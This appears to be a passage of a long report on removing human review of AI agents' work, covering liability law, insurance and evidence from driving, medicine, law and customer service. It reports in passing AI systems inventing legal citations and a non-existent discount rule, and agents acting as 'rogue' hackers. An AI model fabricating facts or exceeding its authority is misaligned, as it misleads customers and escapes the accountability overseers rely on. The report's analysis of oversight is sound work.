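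The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations with autonomous agents. Plumb doesn't give the size of the July sample, but if it was similar, chance could plausibly produce a difference of about 12 percentage points, so the 19-point fall is probably not due to chance alone. August's respondents also included more people with the final say on buying AI, but the share fell within that group too, from 88% to 61%.

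A bigger problem is that the respondents were volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel, and each month's group was different. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which suggests that the groups weren't alike, since so many companies are unlikely to have adopted the tools in a few weeks. The August group may therefore also have differed from July's in its attitude to human approval.

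The surveys also don't measure how many companies restored a check. The 56% consists of 32% that already allow unreviewed changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% that are working towards it. The total would fall if a company that had always had a person approve changes dropped its plan to stop, even though that company would not have restored a check.

The August respondents had reason for caution. Among those whose organisations test agents before release, 61% reported that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that reached customers. This isn't a failure rate, because a company with 100 releases and one failure counts the same as a company whose only release failed. To find out whether businesses are restoring supervision, VentureBeat would need to ask the same companies repeatedly which human checks they have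 removed and which they have since restored.

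## Who answers for work nobody checked

Restoring a check can stop an agent from making more errors, but it doesn't compensate the people its earlier errors harmed. While a clerk approves every refund, the retailer knows whom to ask about a wrong one. Once the clerk stops approving refunds, responsibility may pass to the retailer, the company that built the agent, a professional whose name stays on the work, or an insurer.

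### How responsibility attached to the supervisor

Criminal prosecutors look first for a person who was in control. After the crash in Tempe, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was supposed to be watching, although federal investigators had found that Uber's decisions made the driver's inattention more likely.

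Professionals are often responsible for the work they sign. A lawyer who files an agent's draft without reading it, for example, is still responsible for it. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented.

A refund clerk is in a different position, because employers generally have to pay for mistakes their staff make at work. A customer would claim against the retailer whether or not a clerk had approved the refund. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia applied much the same reasoning to a chatbot on Air Canada's website, which had misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told people, but the tribunal disagreed and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

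Removing the clerk therefore changes little for a customer with a simple claim against the retailer. It matters more when the claim depends on negligence (failing to take reasonable care), because ending a check can itself be careless. A retailer that tested the review with planted errors, set a condition for ending it and recorded why it did so could show a court how it reached the decision. It would have much more evidence than a retailer whose staff gradually stopped reading refunds.

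### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain wrote the transfer of responsibility into law with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A company therefore can't claim that its car drives itself while relying on a person to catch its mistakes.

Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to meet the standard. The Act then distinguishes two kinds of journey:

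- If someone in the car could take over, that person is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, they can't be guilty of an offence that arises from how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car gives them proper notice to take over, they become responsible for the driving again when the notice period ends.
- If nobody in the car has that role, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

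If an authorised car runs a red light, regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation, but the company doesn't simply take on the driver's criminal liability. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they require, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This duty is needed because companies can give regulators incomplete information, as Cruise did in its crash reports.

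A separate law from 2018 governs compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to work out whether a sensor or a software update caused the crash. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The main parts of the 2024 Act aren't yet in force, so the safety drivers in Uber's London cars still have a driver's legal duties. The government plans to introduce the full system in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services available earlier.

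The British solution depends on knowing when the car is driving itself. In professional work, it is often unclear when an agent is in charge. If an agent drafts a letter, a clerk edits one line and another agent sends it, a law would first have to define who was in charge at each point.

### Laws that require a person

Other laws prevent an organisation from removing the person altogether, or give someone the right to bring a person back. Three of them make different demands:

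| Law | When it applies | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI, such as systems for hiring or credit scoring | People must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Decisions based only on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects | The organisation needs a permitted ground for the decision, and usually has to offer human intervention and a way to contest it |
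| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) | Health insurers' decisions on whether treatment is medically necessary | A qualified clinician must make the decision after considering the patient's own history and circumstances |

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The data-protection rule has applied since 2018 and California's law since January 2025.

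Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It doesn't require a person to approve every output, so sampling or escalation might be enough for some systems. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone who clicks "approve" without the time or power to refuse wouldn't meet that standard. But the Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and although it asks that they be aware of automation bias, awareness doesn't guarantee that they can resist it.

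Courts have already examined token human review under the data-protection rule. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber hadn't shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as fully automated. Later that year, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Adding a person who merely passes the score along doesn't avoid the rule.

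A wrongly refused $20 refund probably isn't significant enough to trigger Article 22. Closing a trader's account for suspected refund fraud might be, because the trader could lose their income.

California's law lets insurers automate approvals but prevents AI from denying, delaying or changing care based on medical necessity. Similarly, the retailer could let its agent pay refunds but send refusals to a clerk. A signature alone shouldn't satisfy the law, since the clinician has to consider the individual patient. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a 2023 ProPublica investigation, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through one automated process. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account. Regulators who see only the signature can't detect a cursory review, so they also need to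 know how long the doctor spent and which records the doctor opened.

### Utah's temporary waiver

Utah can suspend a rule that assumes a person is involved, instead of requiring one. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created an office that can adjust how a state rule applies to one company's product for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement. The agreement can initially last up to 12 months, with at most two 12-month extensions, and the state can end it at any time.

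Doctronic's prescription renewals ran up against laws that assume only licensed people prescribe. According to *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, agreements like Doctronic's can relax rules on licensing, on what each profession may do, and on remote prescribing. The waiver doesn't suspend malpractice, criminal or medical privacy law. The 2024 Act also established that consumer protection law still applies when a business uses AI.

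Critics doubted that this left patients with an effective remedy. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published in JAMA Health Forum in March, pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says that its agreements provide no "liability shield" and that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms. Both statements could be accurate, because "broadly" leaves room for narrower disclaimers. A patient who reads the company's terms may not pursue a claim that the state believes they still have.

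The state offers two further protections. Every prescription carries the name and licence of a doctor employed by the company, and the company must either hold malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions or set aside its own money to pay claims. Insurance makes it more likely that a patient who wins a case will get paid. The doctor can approve renewals individually or through a protocol set for the AI, so the name alone doesn't show which method was used.

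In the pilot's last phase, doctors would review only 5–10% of renewals. If the AI kept recommending renewal in 72% of cases, about 650 to 680 of every 1,000 requests would result in a prescription that no doctor had read, each issued under a doctor's name. A patient harmed by one could name that doctor in a complaint. But a malpractice claim usually requires proof that the doctor's care fell below professional standards, and a court might have to judge whether the protocol was careless, rather than the individual prescription. Sheppard Mullin describes liability for AI's part in care as "not yet fully settled".

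The state also maintains that its pilots don't interfere with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. This is correct in the sense that a state waiver can't suspend federal law, but it doesn't establish that federal law allows the renewals.

Federal law allows only licensed practitioners to prescribe prescription drugs, which gives the state a reason to keep a doctor's name on each order. Since 2016, federal law has also excluded some software from the FDA's device rules if it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendation. That exclusion would be much harder to claim once prescriptions reach the pharmacy before any doctor sees them. Ending a human check can therefore change which laws apply to the software, even if the software stays the same.

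Sheppard Mullin adds that a December 2025 presidential order directed federal agencies to look for state AI rules that conflict with national policy. The order favours innovation, as Utah does, but it also favours uniform rules, whereas Utah makes a separate agreement with each company.

### Proposals to make developers pay

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. But *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that existing law doesn't clearly settle whether the developer or the business using the agent is to blame. The main federal hacking law also requires proof of intent, which is hard to get when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of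 Houston, warned that an agent could do something criminal by human standards and leave nobody liable.

Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more optimistic about civil courts. He told a Senate hearing that the common law can adapt old principles to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, under which a victim doesn't have to prove anyone was careless.

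The proposals differ mainly in whom they cover and what the victim must prove:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents, under civil and criminal law (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley described the test as reckless design for developers and reckless deployment for users.
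- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.
- The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits in exchange for transparency. It would leave doctors, lawyers and engineers with their usual malpractice duties, as VentureBeat reported.

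The most recent proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which isn't law. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives outlined it in November as minimum standards that states could exceed (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

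Much would depend on definitions, for example when an agent handles a retailer's refunds. If the agent pays $800 instead of $80, the retailer bears the loss, but it is the developer's customer and so probably not a third party. A shopper whose refund the agent wrongly refuses looks more like a third party, but a court would have to decide whether an ordinary misjudgement is an "unintended action".

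Making only the developer pay also has a drawback, because the retailer then has less reason to take care when it decides whether to keep the clerk, how much the agent can spend and which systems it can reach. If only the retailer pays, the developer has less reason to fix faults that no retailer can see.

Sharing liability answers both objections but makes lawsuits more complicated. A model state bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with shares based on what each contributed to the harm. A victim could generally collect the full amount from one company, which would then have to recover the others' shares from them. The bill would also void contracts in which a developer of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, shifts its liability to a business customer. Otherwise, a small retailer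 might have to accept such a term to get the agent.

The Future of Life Institute's other model bill would hold developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, a defect or "absence of human control", so a developer couldn't defeat a claim just by showing that someone had been supervising.

The European Union has chosen product liability, through a revised directive that covers software, including AI, in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. They can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, so the directive could help an injured patient but not a customer who is owed a refund.

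### Insurance for agents

Insurance can pay for harm without first settling who was to blame, as it does for self-driving cars in Britain. But a business can't assume its existing policy covers an agent. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Some insurers have also sought broader exclusions.

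Insurers' main worry is that many customers could suffer the same loss at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at the same time. A clerk who misunderstands the returns policy affects one shop, but a faulty model update can, in a single day, affect every shop that uses the model.

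Other insurers sell policies designed for AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that can pay for legal claims if an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. A fall in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% might qualify, but errors at the original 5% rate might not. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, audits agents against its own safety standard and offers insurance for those that pass.

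Such policies give a business a reason to measure how well its agent works before it stops checking. But insurers may not be able to price the risk accurately. Car insurers have decades of data on claims and mileage, while the public records of agents' failures don't record how much the agents were used. A retailer should ask an insurer whether the policy covers unsupervised actions, whether a new model version ends the cover, and what happens if the retailer drops a check it described in its application. Employees who switch off approval without telling anyone could leave the company uninsured.

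### Whether a named supervisor protects anyone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society, argues that keeping a person formally in charge can mislead everyone about who controls a system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest person takes the blame for something they barely controlled, which protects the technology and its maker rather than the person.

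The safety driver in Tempe fits part of this description. The driver could have watched the road and didn't, so the blame wasn't arbitrary. But the company had made inattention more likely, and it faced no charges.

Ben Green makes a related case against laws that require human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. The policies can therefore give governments a false sense of security about flawed systems and let them blame front-line staff when something goes wrong. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The poor catch rates in Anthropic's trial are a reason to ask for that evidence, although people did much better in some other tests.

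One argument for keeping a named professional responsible is that otherwise nobody may have to care about the work. A doctor who could lose a licence has a personal reason to object to a careless protocol, and may be harder to overrule than a product manager. A patient can complain about a doctor to a licensing board without paying for a lawsuit or understanding the software. If only the company is responsible, it may close or move abroad.

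These benefits depend on what the named person can do. Utah's doctors could improve care if they can see the sampled errors, change the protocol and stop the renewals without the company's permission. If doctors put their names to thousands of prescriptions and can do none of this, patients get someone to blame but little extra care. Even then, a doctor's licence can support a claim for compensation, provided that the company and its insurer pay rather than leaving the doctor to cover the whole loss.

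The retailer should name a manager as responsible for the decision to stop checking refunds, because the manager can lower the spending limit, pay for a larger sample or bring the clerks back. Clerks should answer only for refunds they saw and had the time and information to judge. The retailer should pay the customer whether the manager or a clerk is responsible.

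## What carries over from one sector to another

Anyone deciding whether to stop checking an agent's work can look at sectors that have already removed a human check. Self-driving cars have the most detailed public record. In medicine, US regulators authorised an AI system in 2018 that detects eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images, more than two years before Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the general public in Phoenix.

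### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if not treated in time. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations. With a system called IDx-DR, staff at a family doctor's practice can do the screening themselves by photographing the patient's eyes. The software then decides whether the patient needs to see a specialist.

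Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The trial went like this:

1. The developers froze the software, so nobody could adjust it during the trial.
2. The team discussed pass marks with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance. The software had to catch more than 85% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of those without it (its specificity).
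3. Clinic staff with four hours' training took the photographs.
4. Professional photographers took wider, more detailed images of the same eyes, and an expert reading centre graded them to establish the right answers.

The software detected the disease in 87.2% of the patients who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The confidence interval for the first figure is 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be below the pass mark. But the cases it missed were mostly milder, and it detected the disease in 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed a threat to their sight.

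The system works alone and misses one patient in eight, but in earlier studies ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same grading standard. Many of the patients would otherwise have had no examination. This makes the decision easier than the retailer's, because the retailer already has a clerk reading every refund.

The trial also showed that a narrow system can miss problems outside its task. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software didn't refer six of them. It wasn't designed to look for glaucoma, but a doctor examining the eye might have noticed. Removing a safety driver caused a similar loss, since nobody was left in the car to move it out of an ambulance's way.

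Other systems followed, each with its own evidence. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of AEYE-DS, a competitor to IDx-DR, on more than 1,200 patients. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR now accepts liability by contract and says that over 1,000 clinics have the system.

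Clinics rarely used AI screening for diabetic eye disease, even when they were allowed to do so without a specialist. Glance's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* (2025) reports that US providers billed for AI screening in only 3,440 of 154,136 diabetic eye-imaging visits between 2021 and 2023, or 2.2%. Researchers blamed the cost of cameras and of connecting the software to patient records, along with low payments of about $40 a test. Scotland, which has a national screening programme, adopted automated triage in 2011, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. A clinic needs equipment and a referral system before it can screen patients without a specialist, whereas a programmer can stop approving an agent's actions by changing a setting.

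### Chest X-rays and mammograms

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark, which allows a company to sell a medical device in Europe, for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The software, ChestLink, had already processed more than 500,000 X-rays in more than a year of supervised use, according to *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement*.

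Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows* describes a test of ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands. ChestLink could clear 15–20% of them as normal, and it passed 99.9% of the abnormal ones to a radiologist. The hospital takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, roughly half of them abnormal. At those rates, ChestLink would clear about 4,000 a year, including about 12 abnormal ones.

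Leiden hasn't let Oxipit's software work alone. Oxipit says that Dutch medical law and the EU AI Act require a doctor to validate each result. Britain's rules on medical radiation require a human signatory, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. Approval to sell autonomous software therefore doesn't give a hospital permission to use it unsupervised. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *German Medical Institute selects Oxipit for chest x-ray AI*, a hospital in Cyprus recently chose Oxipit's semi-autonomous version, which drafts reports. In England, Queen Victoria Hospital (2026) introduced another company's software in August solely to support staff decisions.

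Nash and colleagues also point out that hospitals normally find mistakes by comparing radiologists' reports, which isn't possible if no radiologist has read the X-ray. They propose that radiologists re-read a random sample of the cleared images. In the Leiden example, re-reading 10% of the 4,000 would give about a 70% chance of including at least one of the 12 errors in a year. A hospital would need a larger sample to notice quickly that the software had become worse.

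In September 2026 a Berlin company, Vara, won the first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms without a radiologist. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mark covers only clearly normal images from organised screening, and that at least one radiologist still reads all the rest. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the AI could greatly reduce radiologists' workload. But the company's headline study tested the AI and radiologists working together, and good results from that don't establish how many cancers the AI would miss alone.

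### How Garfield's work gets checked

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) for England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law in spring 2025 as its first purely AI-based law firm. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. A client uploads an invoice, and the software checks whether the claim is within the legal time limit and whether the debtor appears solvent. It can then send a reminder for £2 or a formal letter for £7.50, issue a claim and prepare documents for trial, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

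Fixed rules based on court procedure control what the system's language model does. The system can't propose case law, which prevents it from citing invented decisions, and it takes no step without the client's approval. The SRA says named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must have insurance.

The client's approval is useful for checking facts, such as whether the customer has already paid. It is much less useful for checking legal compliance, because a plumber owed £900 can't be expected to know whether a letter follows the court's rules. Whether it does depends on the software or a lawyer.

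Accounts differ on how much a lawyer checks Garfield's work. At the launch, co-founder Philip Young was checking every output himself, which Law Gazette noted would not be viable if the business grew. Young planned to move to sampling based on risk. In April 2026, *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reported that a lawyer still checked the language model's documents before they went out. Two months later, *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) reported that Garfield had won a case without a lawyer overseeing the work before trial.

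Garfield may have changed its practice in between, but a case decided by June probably began while lawyers were still checking its work. "Overseeing" may mean only that no lawyer ran the case. Either way, one win is weak evidence about the quality of Garfield's work, since a creditor with a signed contract and an unpaid invoice should usually win.

Young told Thomas that lawyers rarely needed to change anything, and that the human check might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". Few corrections could also mean that the lawyers are missing errors. Garfield could test this by planting errors in its drafts, such as a wrong interest calculation or a missed deadline.

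A second firm, LawFairy, which the SRA authorised in February 2026, handles immigration. Its system applies fixed rules to questions such as whether someone qualifies for a visa, and flags matters of judgement for a person. Sönke Lund, a lawyer Thomas interviewed, warned that such a system might not detect that a case involves an exception. It then wouldn't flag the case, and having good human advisers wouldn't help.

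### Customer service and laboratories

Customer service has the least public evidence, although businesses there removed people early. Air Canada's chatbot was already answering passengers without human review when it described a discount rule that did not exist. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and in 2025 it began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Neither company has published an error rate for its chatbot. No regulator requires one, so companies can choose which results to announce.

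*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a more careful arrangement, in which an agent answers customers' emails, records each step and waits for approval before high-risk actions. The example is an illustration, not a working deployment, so it provides no evidence about how many errors the approvals would stop.

Automated laboratories, in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, have borrowed more directly from driving. *Safe-SDL* (2026) takes the operating domain from the SAE's driving standard and turns it into mathematics. If x describes the state of the laboratory, each limit becomes a function that must stay at or below zero:

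cᵢ(x) ≤ 0

A safety limit could be written as a function, such as temperature minus 80 for a reactor that must not exceed 80°C. Separate safety software checks every command the AI sends. If a command would break a limit, the software replaces it with the closest safe one, for example by turning a heater down just enough. Before each physical step, the system also reserves the equipment, simulates the step and tests the simulated result against the limits.

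Automatic correction works only if someone has listed the hazards and the simulation is accurate. It also suits a heater better than a refund. Cutting a $25 refund to fit a $20 limit would either leave the customer $5 short or pay someone who was owed nothing, so the retailer should not adopt it.

### Five sectors compared

| | Driving | Software | Medicine | Law | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
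| Unit of exposure | Mile | Action, session or code change | Examination or prescription | Document or claim | Conversation or refund |
| Time until an error shows | Seconds for a crash | Seconds to months | Hours to years | Often weeks | Days, or never |
| Can someone undo the work? | A crash, no | Often, with a backup, but not a data leak | A prescription before the patient takes it; not harm from a late diagnosis | A draft, yes; a filed claim only partly | Usually, at a cost |
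| Safe fallback | Stop away from traffic | Keep the last working version | Refer to a clinician in time | Pass to a solicitor before the deadline | Hold the case for a clerk |
| Who grants permission | State regulators in California | The company, or the user | Device regulators, plus national or state law | The SRA, in England and Wales | The company |
| Stage reached by late 2026 | Driverless taxis in several US cities | Claude Code no longer asks before each action by default; some teams merge unread code | Eye screening runs without a doctor's reading; doctors still reviewed every Utah renewal in August | Clients approve each step at Garfield; lawyers still checked AI-written documents in April | Chatbots answer alone; little public evidence on refunds |

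The sectors that have removed the most supervision aren't always those where errors do the least harm. Software and customer service have removed much of it partly because a company can drop a check without anyone else's permission. Device approval, national law and the cost of equipment can each stop the process in medicine. The stage a sector has reached is therefore poor evidence of how safe its agents are, and a retailer shouldn't stop checking refunds merely because software teams have stopped reading code.

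### What carries over

Bounded domains appear in every sector where public evidence describes an organisation removing a check with some care. IDx-DR looks for one disease in adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with it. Vara's permission covers only screening, and Garfield handles only small debts. A narrow domain makes it possible to test the cases that matter before release. The domain can be difficult, as with Waymo's driving in dense cities, but somebody has to be able to tell when a case falls outside it.

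Staged release is also common, though eye screening shows it isn't always necessary. IDx-DR went from a trial to working alone, without years of doctors approving its results. The trial could replace that supervised period because each patient was a separate case, experts could establish the right answer, and the software didn't change. The same approach is possible for chest X-rays, but Oxipit also built up a record under supervision. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, a product listing, recommends the autonomous version for departments that already use the semi-autonomous one.

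A refund agent fits the trial model less well, because fraud and some other problems arise only once the agent can pay customers. The retailer can use a trial to decide whether to begin, but it still needs to remove supervision in stages.

Fallbacks carry over if organisations measure whether they work. In the eye trial, the software flagged 238 patients for referral and couldn't get usable images of another 33, so 271 of the 852 patients with expert gradings (32%) would have needed a person. The researchers had recruited extra high-risk patients, so an ordinary clinic might refer fewer. A referral helps only if the patient goes. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins Medicine and found that AI screening was associated with more at-risk patients going to an eye specialist. The retailer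 could similarly count how many refunds the agent escalates and how many of those a clerk resolves on time.

Reversal conditions should carry over most easily, because any organisation can decide in advance which event would make it restore human supervision. Public examples are rare outside driving. Nash and colleagues call for monitoring and re-reads, but they don't propose an error rate at which a hospital would have radiologists read everything again. Without one, a hospital could find more missed cancers than it expected and still have no agreed reason to act.

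### What may not carry over

The mile is an unusually convenient unit for measuring error rates because it is the same for people and machines, and American states already estimate how many miles people drive. An eye examination is nearly as good, since each one covers the same task. Legal documents are a poor unit because they cover different tasks. If Garfield sends 1,000 reminders and files ten claims, one bad claim gives it an error rate of about 0.1% per document but 10% per claim. Professional agents therefore need a separate count for each type of work.

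The human error rate is also harder to establish than the comparison with driving suggests. The three estimates for ophthalmologists ranged from 33% to 73%, and Abràmoff and colleagues didn't have doctors examine the trial's patients for comparison. Depending on which estimate a regulator chose, IDx-DR would appear slightly better than a specialist or more than twice as good. The retailer can avoid this problem by running its clerk and agent in parallel, but the result will apply only to its own clerks and cases.

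Failures are much less visible in most professional work than on the road. A patient wrongly told that an X-ray is normal may not learn of the error until a tumour has grown. Mistakes in lawsuits seem easier to catch because the other side has a strong reason to look for them, except when a debtor doesn't respond and the court gives judgment by default. Garfield can apply for such judgments, so it would learn more by checking a larger share of the undefended claims than by waiting for complaints.

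A regulator can stop a robotaxi fleet, as California's DMV did with Cruise. The SRA could withdraw Garfield's authorisation, and medical regulators can take a device off the market. A company that uses an agent for refunds or code has no regulator with a comparable duty to watch it. The supplier may be able to withdraw the model from all its customers at once, but it can't see most of their errors. The company therefore has to do for itself part of what the DMV does for driving, including appointing someone who can stop the agent without the sales manager's consent.

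### The case for and against the driving analogy

Cheng and colleagues take self-driving as their model. They argue that agents should start by giving advice, then share work with people, then handle limited tasks under review, and then act more freely within limits that people can audit, with each step depending on demonstrated reliability. In support of this argument, driving companies did collect evidence at one stage before moving to the next, and Waymo's later crash record is good. But Cheng and colleagues have no comparison showing that agents introduced this way cause less harm than agents introduced another way.

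Brunner (2026), in *Who's Gonna Drive You Home?*, calls the analogy between self-driving cars and office work "imperfect but instructive". Brunner argues that self-driving car companies spent the longest on the last few per cent of situations, and that offices will have the same trouble with exceptions. A car, however, needs near-total reliability because lives are at stake, while an office can get much of the benefit of AI and still keep a person to review the work. This is a good argument for leaving difficult refunds to a clerk. The argument is weaker for prescriptions, where an error can also kill, and for code, which agents may produce faster than anyone can read.

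A further objection is that software spreads faster than cars. Waymo took about six years from opening its driverless service in Phoenix to reach roughly 4,500 vehicles, partly because somebody had to build each one. Anthropic could change the default for most of its Claude Code subscribers with a software update. Slow growth gave driving companies time to notice faults before many people were exposed. A business using an agent has to create that delay deliberately, for example by capping the number of refunds a day. Software can spread quickly among cars too, as when Waymo's faulty software for handling school buses reached most of its fleet within weeks.

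In some sectors, agents also face people who want them to fail. A fraudster who fools the refund agent gets paid, whereas a pedestrian who steps in front of a robotaxi gains only a few seconds. Patients at an eye screening have no such motive, so a trial there doesn't need to include many attempts at deception. Garfield falls between these cases because its software reads replies from debtors who would rather not pay. The retailer should pay people to attack its agent before release, though crash statistics from driving are little help in designing that test.

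Frequent version changes are a problem for driving too, but medicine has dealt with them more strictly. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes what the maker of the original eye system did when it paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera. It ran a new study at eight sites, with measures registered in advance and input from the FDA. Enrolment alone took almost nine months. A retailer whose supplier changes the model every two months couldn't run a study like that for each version, but it can ask the supplier to keep the old version available while it tests the new one, and go back to reviewing refunds if the supplier refuses.

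The analogy with driving is more useful for deciding the order of the steps than how fast to take them. Driving shouldn't be the only model, because medicine is a better one for testing a fixed version of an agent against known answers, and finance or fraud prevention may be better for dealing with attackers.

### Whether one sector's record is evidence in another

A low crash rate gives the retailer almost no information about its refund agent's error rate. The tasks, software and causes of failure are different, and no calculation can convert crashes per mile into errors per refund. Even within one task, a system's record in one setting may not hold in another. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had caught 97% of cases in a laboratory test, ten percentage points more than in the clinics. Part of the gap arose because the clinical trial used a stricter standard, with images that covered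 more of the retina, but a clinic relying on the laboratory figure would still have underestimated how many patients the software would miss.

Methods transfer much better because they don't depend on the subject. The rule of three works for X-rays as it does for refunds, with the same caveats, and a hospital can plant images known to be abnormal among those it re-reads. Each organisation still has to collect its own numbers.

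Evidence about human reviewers carries over only in part. Radiologists, doctors, programmers and a safety driver have all missed errors while relying on automation, so a law firm has good reason to suspect that its own reviewers will too. But reviewers stopped about 14% of harmful actions in one test and 60% in another, so the firm can't assume either rate will apply to its own reviewers.

Evidence of failure also carries over between sectors better than evidence of success, particularly when two companies use the same model. Suppose Garfield found that its model misread dates on handwritten invoices. A retailer using that model should test its refund agent on handwritten receipts at once, because the agent may well have the same fault. If the model had instead read a thousand of Garfield's invoices without a mistake, the retailer would still need to run the test, since its receipts might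 be creased, faded or forged.
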